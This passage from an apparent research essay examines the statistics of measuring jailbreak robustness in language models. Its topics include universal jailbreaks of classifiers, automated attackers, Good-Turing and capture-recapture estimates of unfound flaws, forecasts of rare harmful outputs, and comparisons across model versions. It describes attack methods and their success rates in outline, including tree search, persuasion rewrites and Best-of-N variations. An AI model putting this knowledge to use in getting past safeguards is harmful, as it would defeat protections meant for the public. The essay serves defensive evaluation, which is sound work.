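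The production version received the fewest queries. If it had been as weak as the last generation, with four universal jailbreaks per 695,000 queries, testers would have found 1.1 on average and none about 32% of the time. Their failure to find one is therefore weak evidence of an improvement by itself. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that testers have found no universal jailbreak "yet" and that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

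The automated attacker in UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* later produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. Government testers had earlier found a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic responded by restructuring the safeguards instead of just patching the flaw.

Academic defences have a worse record. Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Stronger, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, so the original rates were low because the attacks were weak. The defences were mainly research prototypes, without the monitoring and account bans of a commercial product, so released systems may not fail at the same rate. But developers should give little weight to a claim that a new defence stopped every attack its inventors tried until somebody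 else has tried to break it.

A model without a known universal jailbreak can still have many ordinary ones. Claude Fable 5 had no universal jailbreak on FAR.AI's leaderboard. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* tested the model on a much broader list of goals, without a finished product's filters, and tree search succeeded on 6% of the goals.

### Evidence about cost

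We can learn something from failed searches, even if this record suggests that a flaw nearly always exists and somebody usually finds it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that a model has an easy flaw, a 40% chance that it has only hard flaws, and a 20% chance that it has none. An attacker who finds easy flaws 95% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time then searches and finds nothing.

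| | Before the search | After it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Easy flaw | 40% | 3% |
| Hard flaws only | 40% | 62% |
| No flaw | 20% | 34% |

The failed search has almost eliminated the chance of an easily found flaw, but it is only weak evidence that no flaw exists, because the chance of some flaw has dropped only from 80% to about two thirds. For most attackers, what matters is how hard a flaw is to find, because they have limited time and money and can turn to other models or other crimes.

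By the rule of three, if discoveries come at a constant average rate and n hours pass without one, the average effort per discovery is probably at least n/3 hours. This minimum is 75 hours of skilled work for the two expert teams, and about 1,570 hours, or nine months of full-time work, for the first test of Constitutional Classifiers. Having to spend 75 hours might deter a hobbyist but probably not a criminal group. Having to spend nine months would deter many criminal groups as well.

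These are averages over everyone who tried, and the best attackers need much less effort. The people who found the four universal jailbreaks of the last-generation classifiers reported taking 27 hours on average, although testers as a whole sent about 174,000 queries for each one. The single universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours. An attacker who has found one before can plan on something closer to 27 hours, but one who doesn't know whether they are unusually talented has to plan on the whole group's effort per jailbreak.

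Safeguards that make attacks harder without stopping all of them can still prevent harm if the attacker needs a lot of help. Constitutional Classifiers are mainly meant to stop people without expertise, who would need detailed and correct answers at many stages of making a weapon. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If partial information were useless, the chance of getting through ten steps would be 0.6%, and through 20 steps 0.004%. This calculation treats the steps as independent, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. A method that works at one step will often work at the next. They concentrate on universal jailbreaks because these remove the obstacle at every step at once.

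Tests can also understate how hard an attack would be in normal use. Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged throughout the week-long demo in February 2025, but in normal use it could update them and investigate people who keep triggering them. UK AISI's automated attack used 660,000 queries, on accounts that were exempt from bans. If a provider blocked half of all requests and banned each account after 100 blocked requests, the same attack would use up 3,300 accounts, which somebody would probably notice.

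The same attack also shows the risk of relying on how much money and effort an attack takes. The 660,000 queries cost only about $330. Most of the effort went into months of research, which nobody has to repeat once the method is known. UK AISI withheld some of the details and the code, and a researcher at a leading company still needed several weeks to reproduce the attack with the institute's help. If UK AISI had published everything, the next attacker might have needed only a few hundred dollars instead of months of expert work, even though the classifiers had not changed.

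Better attackers also need less time. Anvil took one or two days to find biological jailbreaks that had taken people weeks, so a time estimate based on human testers may already be too high for anyone who can build or obtain a similar tool. A developer who reports how long an attack takes should therefore give the date and describe the attacker, as in "in November 2026, expert teams without automated tools needed at least 75 hours on average".

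Some attackers will keep trying almost no matter how much work it takes. A government that wants one particular answer can spend thousands of hours on it and keep the method secret, so the developer may never learn that the safeguards failed. To rule out success by such an attacker, the developer would have to show that no flaw exists. If the prior probability of a flaw is 99%, and a search that would find an existing flaw 90% of the time finds nothing, there is still a 91% chance that a flaw exists.

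## Can undiscovered flaws be estimated?

When a search does find flaws, how often it finds the same ones again is also evidence of how many it missed. If an attacker keeps finding the same few flaws, it has probably found most of the ones it can find, but if nearly every successful attack exposes a new flaw, many more probably remain. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species live in a forest after catching only some of them.

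### The chance of finding something new

The Good-Turing estimate is the simplest formula of this kind. After n attempts,

P(next attempt finds a new flaw) ≈ f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of flaws that turned up exactly once. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. To see why it works, pick any attempt and imagine that it had come last. It would have been a discovery only if it found a flaw that no other attempt found, and this is true of exactly f₁ attempts out of n.

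Suppose 10,000 attempts expose 12 flaws, five of them once and two of them twice. The chance that the next attempt finds a new flaw is about 5/10,000, so the attacker should need roughly 2,000 more attempts for the next discovery. A related formula, the Chao1 estimator, gives the total number of flaws:

total ≈ flaws seen + f₁² / (2f₂),

where f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. Here that is 12 + 25/4, or about 18.

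In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied these formulas from ecology to fuzzing. Each test input counts as an animal, and the path it takes through the program's code is its species. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer, AFL, on an image-processing library for a week.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths taken exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths taken exactly twice | 70 | 42 |
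| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of reachable paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

No input crashed the program, but a new crash would also have counted as a new path. The chance that the next input reveals a crash is therefore at most the chance that it reveals a new path. Edsger Dijkstra objected that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Böhme answers that testing can still show how unlikely the next input is to reveal one.

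The total number of paths was harder to estimate. The total calculated from the 12-hour figures was about 6,370 paths, but after a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408.

Fuzzing let Böhme count paths through a program even when there were no crashes to count, which helped a great deal. Testers of language models can't do the same, because a prompt does not take one of a few thousand recognisable paths through a model. If they count only successful attacks and find none, f₁ and the estimate are both zero, so they can use only the rule of three. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts Good-Turing to other machine-learning systems by also counting situations that the data covers too thinly. This works if someone can list the situations in which a system will be used, which is much easier for a sensor than for a chatbot.

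### When the estimate goes wrong

In the campaign described earlier, 5,000 attempts produced 60 successes with three tricks, which worked 48, nine and three times. No trick worked exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt reveals a new trick is zero. If the same successes are instead counted by wording, and 44 wordings appeared once and eight appeared twice, the estimated chance of finding a new successful wording is 0.9% per attempt, and the Chao1 estimate is another 121 undiscovered wordings. An estimate of undiscovered flaws therefore means little without the rule used to tell flaws apart.

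Small samples cause further trouble. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses Good-Turing for a different purpose, gives a guarantee due to McAllester and Ortiz. For n independent draws, the estimate is within

1/n + 2.42 √(ln 80 / n)

of the truth with at least 95% confidence. For 5,000 attempts this comes to about seven percentage points, in a campaign where only 1.2% of attempts succeeded at all. Getting the guaranteed error down to a tenth of a percentage point would take about 26 million attempts. This is a worst case, and typical errors are smaller.

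The estimate can also be too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, point out that one input usually passes through many blocks of code. If the first input covers 23 blocks, Good-Turing returns 23/1, which can't be a probability because it is greater than 1. They instead count the inputs that cover at least one block no other input covers, which cut the median error to about a fifth across eight programs. Estimates for jailbreaks that combine several tricks need the same correction.

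These estimates assume that the chance of finding any particular flaw stays constant, but in an adaptive search it changes. Modern fuzzers keep every input that reached new code and make further changes to it, so a bug that was almost unreachable on the first day may be two small changes away from a saved input on the third. Böhme's first study found the estimates reasonably accurate even for AFL, which works this way. However, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk in adaptive campaigns, and that an engineer who trusts them might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

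Nobody has fully solved this problem even for fuzzers. Lee and Böhme compared three estimators designed for adaptive campaigns. One was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and by about 2,600 on average. The other two were too high, by average factors of about 30 and 70. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, note that estimates of the total tend to be too low. They plan to test a proposed remedy, which is to wait until the number of items seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. Böhme's campaign had not reached that point after 24 hours, when 95 items had been seen once and 42 twice.

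An AI attacker that works out why a model refused a request adapts far more than a fuzzer does. A flattening discovery curve may therefore mean only that the attacker has exhausted one approach and not yet found another.

### Two searches and their overlap

Ecologists can also estimate a population by sampling it twice, a method known as capture-recapture. They net some fish, mark them, put them back and net again. If a quarter of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the fish in the lake. For two independent searches that find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with m in common,

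total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

Anthropic's comparison of Anvil with human testers allows such an estimate. Claude sorted samples of both sides' attack records into 54 strategies. According to 智东西, 30 appeared on both sides, 18 only in the human records and six only in Anvil's, so people found 48 and Anvil found 36. Anvil found 30 of the 48 human strategies, or 62.5%. If it found the same share of all strategies, the total is 36 / 0.625, or about 58, and the two sides together missed about four.

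The estimate is weak and probably too low. The formula assumes that Anvil was no more likely to find a strategy that people had found than one they had missed, but in practice both searches tend to find the obvious strategies and miss the obscure ones. Suppose there are 50 obvious strategies and 50 obscure ones, and each of two searchers finds 40 of the obvious and two of the obscure. They will have about 32 in common, so the formula estimates a total of 42 × 42 / 32, or about 55. Together they have found 52, so they appear to have missed about three strategies when they have actually missed 48.

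Anvil and the human testers probably also tended to try similar attacks. Researchers can give Anvil opening strategies, and Claude has presumably learned from people's descriptions of jailbreaks. Both would increase the overlap and lower the estimate.

Sampling the records makes this worse because it tends to miss rare strategies, which are the ones the estimate is supposed to account for. A strategy found in hundreds of conversations will almost certainly appear in the sample, but one found in only two probably won't. If every strategy had the same chance of appearing, sampling would do little harm, because the overlap would shrink in proportion. Some of the 18 "human-only" strategies may also occur in Anvil records that nobody sampled.

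Errors in Claude's grouping could raise or lower the estimate. If six of the 30 common strategies each combined two different methods, one human and one Anvil's, the true overlap would be 24. The estimate would rise to 72, of which 60 had been seen, so the number missed would triple to 12. If three of Anvil's six exclusive strategies were human ones described differently, the estimate would fall to 52, of which 51 had been seen.

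A missed strategy may not be dangerous. The strategies that only humans found had a median score of 0.38, against 0.65 for those that only Anvil found, so Anvil mostly missed weaker strategies. The capture-recapture estimate doesn't show whether the strategies that both humans and Anvil missed are also weak.

Anthropic may already have the data for a better estimate. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) mentions hundreds of participants in its bug bounty. If the company recorded which strategies each participant used, it could apply Chao1 to the strategies that only one or two people used, instead of treating all the participants as a single search.

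### Extrapolating from near misses

Tests normally record a refused query only as a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) also measures how close the query came to succeeding, using its elicitation probability p, the chance that a randomly sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries that both fail in a test can have very different values of p, such as one in 1,000 and one in a billion.

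Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will contain more extreme ones. Let pₙ be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that for large n

log(−log pₙ) ≈ c − d log n.

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extend it to larger n. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by another third with every further factor of ten, the most dangerous query in 10,000 should succeed about 0.2% of the time, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 1.7%.

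The researchers tested this on several Claude models from 2024, using requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these tests, the "behaviour" was one specific harmful sentence or keyword, because calculating its probability takes little compute.

| What they forecast | Queries tested | Queries forecast | Average error, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the most dangerous query | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 50 |
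| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 20 |

In the first row, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have averaged an error of about 3,000-fold or more for the overall average to be 50. These large errors are less bad than they look, because the average absolute error was under two percentage points, so they were mostly on tiny probabilities. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

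In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for keywords. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the most dangerous query would succeed more than half the time.

The weak point is the assumed shape of the tail, the distribution of the rare, most dangerous queries, because a developer can't tell from the small test that they have picked the wrong shape. Jones and colleagues also tried a plausible alternative that fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test instead of a line to the top ten. When they forecast how many queries would exceed a set probability, the bell curve was wrong by an average factor of 2,000 or more, compared with six or seven for their own method.

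### Power laws in repeated attempts

Jones and colleagues forecast what happens as the number of different queries grows. In related work, researchers keep the list of goals fixed and estimate how many the attacker will achieve with more attempts at each. In Best-of-N jailbreaking, the attacker sends N random variations of a request and needs only one to succeed. Hughes and colleagues found in 2024 that the success rate follows a curve close to a power law as N grows.

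Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive such a curve from differences between goals. Easy goals break early, so the ones that remain are increasingly hard. If the goals' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, then for large N

share unbroken after N attempts ≈ share unbroken after n × (n/N)^α.

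A small α means that many goals are very hard to break. If 60% of goals are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 24% will be unbroken after 1,000 attempts and 9.5% after 10,000. From 100 attempts per goal, Feng and colleagues predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler method. (Their introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66.)

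They also found that which attack works better can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, simple random changes to the text worked less well than a more sophisticated attack at one attempt, but better by the fifteenth.

The formula forecasts that every goal will eventually break, because a beta distribution assumes that every goal has a success probability above zero. If half the goals are unbreakable by this method, the success rate will stop at 50% while the forecast continues towards 100%. 100 attempts per goal are too few to distinguish an unbreakable goal from one that breaks once in 100,000 attempts.

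Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law itself. In Biroli's model, an attempt must cross a barrier whose height varies by request, and extremely hard requests are rarer than under a beta distribution, so the exponent rises with the number of attempts. With values fitted to one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the formula predicts that 37% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts and 0.4% after 10,000. A power law with its exponent fixed at the 100-attempt value would leave 3.7% unbroken after 10,000 attempts, about nine times as many. At 1,000 attempts, the two forecasts differ by only about five percentage points.

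Biroli tested open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, checking forecasts made from at most 100 variations of each request against the results of attacks that used 10,000. Most of the tests added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, in an amount chosen to make jailbreaks neither very rare nor very common. A well-defended commercial model could behave differently from the models in these laboratory tests.

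Other methods help testers use their attempts better. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ranks prompts that produced no failure in five responses, using their text and their similarity to other prompts. Retesting the top 10% recovered 25.4% of a Qwen model's hidden failures and 18.7% of a Gemma model's, while a random choice would recover 10%. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) predicts how many responses a prompt will take to produce its first unsafe one.

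*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes rare harmful outputs easier to measure by constructing an unsafe version of the model that produces them often. Testers can sample from that version and weight each harmful output according to how likely the original model was to produce it. This requires access to the model's parameters and an automated judge that recognises harmful outputs.

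### The limit on very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers met the same problem when software took over flight controls. A common target for the most critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why testing can't show that a system meets this target. After a given number of hours without a failure, a tester with no other strong evidence should expect only about a 50% chance that the system will run that long again without one. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so 10,000 copies running in parallel would need more than 11 years to complete that much testing.

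Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and showed that combining several versions of a program doesn't avoid the problem. Engineers can have separate teams each write a version, then use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, a given pair will fail together once in a million. But testers can't confirm that the failures are independent without observing how often they coincide, which takes as much testing as they were hoping to avoid.

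AI developers have this problem when they layer safeguards. Suppose a model refuses 99.9% of attacks and a classifier stops 99.9%. Together they let through one attack in a million only if they fail independently, and a disguise that gets an attack past the model may well get it past the classifier too.

Language models are at least much cheaper to test than aircraft. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one query in a billion gets a dangerous answer takes three billion queries without a failure. UK AISI paid about $330 for its 660,000 queries. At that rate, three billion would cost $1.5 million, which a large developer could afford. But a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would flag 30 million of them, and a less sensitive judge might miss the few real failures.

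The forecasts by Jones and colleagues avoid this amount of testing because they use near misses, which provide information that a plain pass or fail does not. Littlewood and Strigini's tester had no comparable information. But the forecasts require a stronger assumption, that the tail keeps its shape far beyond the test. Jones and colleagues checked this over at most three orders of magnitude, while they estimate that deployed models receive billions of queries a day. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating over six orders of magnitude, and nobody can check the last three without running the enormous test that the forecast was meant to replace.

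### Which estimates survive an adaptive attacker?

Aircraft software mostly faces weather and hardware faults, rather than attackers searching for its weaknesses. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) says that a Good-Turing estimate covers an attacker whose resources are similar to or less than the tester's and whose tool is no more efficient. Developers worry most about attackers who exceed those limits.

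Franco's attacks on Opus 4.8 show how wrong the estimate can be. Even if each of the 80 successes with fixed disguises had exposed a different flaw, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of finding a new one would have been only 0.17% per attempt. Tree search, which sends several messages per attempt and reads the replies, succeeded on 8.52% of goals, and no analysis of the fixed disguises could have predicted that.

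The forecasts of repeated attempts have the same restriction. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt, and they leave changes in the kind of query to later work. Biroli's model excludes methods such as PAIR, which revise each prompt based on the last response.

These forecasts are still useful when they are high. An adaptive attacker can always choose to send random variations, so if 1,000 of them would break 76% of goals, an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts can break at least that many, provided that the developer doesn't ban the account first. A low forecast doesn't rule out a higher success rate, because the attacker may have a more effective method. Capture-recapture estimates are also more informative when they are high. If two searches find few of the same flaws, many flaws probably remain, but a large overlap may just mean that both searchers had the same ideas.

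Developers can make Good-Turing more robust by treating each whole search as one trial. An attacker can adapt freely within a search, as long as it starts the next one afresh. Suppose 20 independent teams find 12 flaws. Six of these were each found by only one team, and four teams account for all six. The next team should find 6/20, or 0.3, new flaws on average, and its chance of finding at least one is about 4/20, or 20%. Twenty expert teams would be expensive, but automated attackers could supply the trials cheaply. Anvil ran about 649 sessions in Anthropic's test of hidden reasoning alone. With only 20 teams the estimate is rough, and it applies to another team of the same kind. A team with a better model, or with an idea that none of the 20 had, could find many more flaws.

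## How should rates be compared across model versions?

Developers update their models every few months, and a release decision often depends on whether the new version is harder to attack than the old one. Subtracting one version's attack success rate from the other's is a valid comparison only if the tests stayed the same, and they have usually changed a lot.

### A gap that shrank

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, measures how much jailbreaks weaken a model's safeguards. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight models with downloadable weights, first in plain form and then disguised by known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. This increase of 7.57 percentage points is the "resilience gap". The gap was 19.8 points in version 0.5 of the benchmark, but Maple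 and colleagues warn against concluding that models have become much more resistant, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all differ between the two versions.

The choice of models could explain most of the fall. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the old result. The overall average was 7.57, so the five larger models must have averaged roughly zero. Testing only small models would therefore have shown no progress, while testing only large ones would have shown that jailbreaks hardly work.

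Three of the large models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe responses to the disguised requests than to the plain ones. They may have recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or answered in a form the judge couldn't read. Maple and colleagues can't tell which, and only recognising the jailbreaks would count as robustness.

A resilience gap can also shrink because a model gets worse. If a new version gives unsafe responses to 12% of plain requests instead of 5%, while the rate for disguised requests stays at 20%, the gap falls from 15 points to 8.

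A change of judge rescales the gap. If a judge makes the same errors on plain and disguised requests, then by the formula for judge error given earlier

observed gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap.

A judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would measure a true gap of 20 points between two versions as 17, and one with 80% and 85% would measure it as 13. Compared with human labels, the MLCommons judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. These error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of safe responses would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, and the reported rates were 11% and 19%. The responses that people labelled were probably harder to judge than most. The judge's error rates on the whole benchmark are therefore unknown, so nobody can correct the gap for them.

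### What changes between releases

| What changes | How it can move the success rate |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A better attacker finds more of the same flaws |
| Goals | More goals from a weak area raise the rate |
| Judge | A stricter judge confirms fewer successes |
| Budget | More attempts or longer searches break more goals |
| System prompt | Different standing instructions make the model more or less cautious |
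| Safeguards | The developer adjusts a classifier without changing the model |
| Refusal of harmless requests | A model that refuses more of everything is harder to attack |
| Ability | A more capable model completes more of the harmful tasks it attempts |

Testers who plan ahead can keep the attacker, goals, judge, budget and system prompt the same across model versions. Safeguards, refusals and ability are properties of the target model, so testers have to measure them.

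Safeguards can change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a "temporarily wider safety margin" against cybersecurity jailbreaks, adopted while the company worked to reduce false alarms. If Anthropic later narrows the margin, attacks on Opus 5.5 may succeed more often even though the model is the same. A published rate therefore needs a date and a description of the safeguards as well as a model name.

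The same document shows why refusals matter when comparing versions. In tests without the production safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, but it also refused malicious requests least often. An attack success rate would reflect the greater compliance with malicious requests but not the greater help to honest users. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol resists prompt injection better than earlier models, and it also tested for excessive refusals and loss of ability and found neither.

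A more capable model can have a higher attack success rate even if its safeguards work as well as before. Suppose that, without safeguards, an old model completes 40% of a set of simulated cyberattacks and a new one completes 80%. If the safeguards stop nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the success rate doubles from 4% to 8%, and the new system is more dangerous. To separate changes in ability from changes in the safeguards, testers have to run both versions with the safeguards off as well as on.

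A model's ability also affects whether a jailbreak works. A weak model that can't decode a request written in cipher will fail harmlessly. Maple and colleagues suggest this may be one reason encoding tricks produced unsafe responses at most 14.9% of the time, compared with 35.7% for role-play and templates. A later version could look less robust only because it has learned to read ciphers.

### Old attacks and new attackers

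The easiest way to compare two versions is to take the attacks that worked on the old one and replay them on the new one. This makes the new version look safer even if the two are identical. Suppose a tester has 1,000 attacks, each of which works 10% of the time on either version. About 100 will succeed against the old version. If the tester replays those 100 on the new version, about ten will succeed, and the new version will seem to block 90% of known attacks. But replaying them on the old version would also produce about ten successes.

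Developers also usually fix known attacks, which further inflates the new model's apparent safety. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that after one jailbreak technique for Fable 5 prompted US export controls, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". That is good evidence that the fix works, but it covers only one technique.

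Replaying old attacks can make a new version look much safer than it is against an attacker who adapts. In Anthropic's tests of the classifiers that protect Claude's hidden reasoning, the share of fixed attacks that got through fell from 31.5% to 0.4% as the company updated the classifiers, 智东西 reports. That is nearly an 80-fold improvement, but Anvil, which adapts its attacks to the responses, needed only about three times as many requests as before.

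Switching to a stronger attacker between versions can make a model's safeguards look weaker even if they haven't changed. Anvil succeeded on 95% of Anthropic's cyberattack tasks, while its predecessor succeeded on 60%. If a developer had tested the old version of a model with the predecessor and the new version with Anvil, the safeguards would have seemed to become much weaker.

Neither the old attacker nor a new one is enough on its own to compare model versions. The old one misses weaknesses that attackers can now find, and with a new one, a change in the rate may come from the improved attacker rather than the model.

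### The crossed design

The solution is to run both attackers against both models. In this invented example, each percentage is the share of goals broken.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacker | 20% | 4% |
| New attacker | 50% | 25% |

A developer who tested each model with the attacker available at the time would report that the attack success rate rose from 20% to 25%. Testing both models with only the old attacker would instead show a fall from 20% to 4%. The bottom row, which uses the strongest available attacker, is the best summary for a release decision. The success rate there is half as high for the new model as for the old one, but the attacker still succeeds on a quarter of the goals.

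The table also shows that the improvement depends on the attacker. In the chess-style model introduced earlier, replacing the target should divide every attacker's odds by the same factor. In the table, the old attacker's odds fall by a factor of six (from 1:4 to 1:24) and the new attacker's by a factor of three (from 1:1 to 1:3). If the new attacker's odds had also fallen sixfold, it would have broken 14% of goals instead of 25%. One likely explanation is that the developer fixed the flaws that the old attacker was good at finding.

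The main extra work is running the new attacker on the old model. This requires the old model, its system prompt and its safeguards in working order. A developer can archive them, but outside testers lose access when the developer retires a model, so they should run new attackers on it before then. The same judge should also score all four sets of responses. If the testers saved the old responses, they can have a new judge score them without repeating any attacks.

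An attacker developed on one of the models being compared has an unfair advantage against it. MLCommons used Qwen 2.5 7B to help write the prompts for one of its attacks and then tested the same model. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated that model's resilience gap. An attacker developed on the old version of a model will tend to make the new version look safer by comparison.

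### Three Claude models and a missing test

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* compares model versions in unusual detail. Its first edition, in June 2026, covered Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and Franco later added Fable 5.1. The study used the same 7,826 goals for all three models and counted a success only if at least four of the same five judges confirmed it.

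Franco used four families of attack on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, namely tree search, iterative refinement, persuasion and fixed disguises, but only tree search and persuasion on Fable 5.1. A persuasion attack rewrites the request once, for instance by appealing to authority, and gets no feedback from the target. Opus 4.8 also faced 66,954 attempts, while Fable 5.1 faced 15,652. The totals of confirmed jailbreaks, 1,315 for Opus 4.8 and 1,282 for Fable 5.1, are therefore not comparable. The table uses only the attacks that all three models faced.

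| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Both, if one judge's vote is enough | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| Both, if all five judges must agree | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |
| Attempts that got any response | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

Attacks succeeded about half as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8, but they succeeded more often on Fable 5.1, a point release, than on either earlier model. With 15,652 attempts per model, chance can't explain differences of this size, but a change of attacker might explain some of them. Franco attacked the earlier models with a version of Qwen3-32B and Fable 5.1 with a version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B. Franco says that testing the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the matter and that nobody has done it.

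Franco gives several reasons to think that the attacker was not the whole explanation. One is that a stronger attacker should do better by about the same factor with both methods, whereas the success rate rose 18-fold for persuasion and only 1.7-fold for tree search. That assumption seems doubtful, because a persuasion attack gets one chance and so depends entirely on how well the attacker writes, while tree search can recover from a poor first prompt. A better writer might well improve more at persuasion. A more convincing reason is that tree search's success rate on child-safety goals fell from 10.17% against Fable 5 to 5.49% against Fable 5.1. A stronger attacker would not make a target safer, so the target must have changed there, but this does not explain the increases elsewhere.

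Franco concludes that the direction of the change is defensible but its size is uncertain. That seems right for persuasion, because an 18-fold change is a lot to attribute to the difference between two attackers of similar size from the same family. The evidence on tree search is weaker, because the model that scored responses during the search also changed, which could have lowered the rate for Fable 5.1. The judges confirmed 94% of the successes that the new scorer flagged, against 60% of those that the old one flagged on Fable 5. The new scorer may have had fewer false alarms because it was stricter, in which case it may also have rejected more real successes, which the judges never saw.

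Refusals also complicate the comparison, because Fable 5 returned nothing to 44% of attempts. Among attempts that got a response, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. Most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 disappears in these rates, so Franco attributes it largely to refusals. But the rate over all attempts is still the better measure of misuse, because an attacker gains nothing from an empty response and because the rates among answered attempts cover different prompts for each model. The empty responses would be a fault if Fable 5 also often gave them to harmless requests, but the campaign contained only harmful ones.

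Leaving out the empty responses changes the persuasion rates only slightly, to 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%. The loss of resistance to persuasion is therefore the study's strongest evidence of a real decline.

The model that comes last can change with the number of judges who must agree that an attack succeeded and with the goals tested. Opus 4.8 does worst if one judge's vote is enough, and Fable 5.1 does worst if three or more are required. An overall rate also doesn't show how results differ between types of goal. On cybersecurity goals, attacks succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.28% against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1, so a developer mainly worried about cyberattacks would see Fable 5.1 as a large improvement on Opus 4.8. But on psychological manipulation, 45.6% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, the highest rate for any model in any of the 55 subcategories.

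### Training against the test

OpenAI has used its automated attackers to train every production model since GPT-5.3, with a stronger attacker each time. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's success rate has fallen with every release. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

The 0.05% rate is still evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol learned to resist GPT-Red's methods. OpenAI measured it in environments that it had kept out of training, so the model can't simply have memorised the scenarios. GPT-Red's attack that imitates the target's own reasoning, for instance, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and now succeeds less than 10% of the time.

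But testing a model in new environments doesn't measure its resistance to new attack methods. During training, GPT-Red's success rate repeatedly fell, then recovered as it found new strategies. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using its attacks on GPT-5.6, so GPT-Red had no chance to adapt to GPT-5.6's defenses. The 0.05% success rate may therefore be another temporary dip, which OpenAI could check by training GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 Sol and measuring again.

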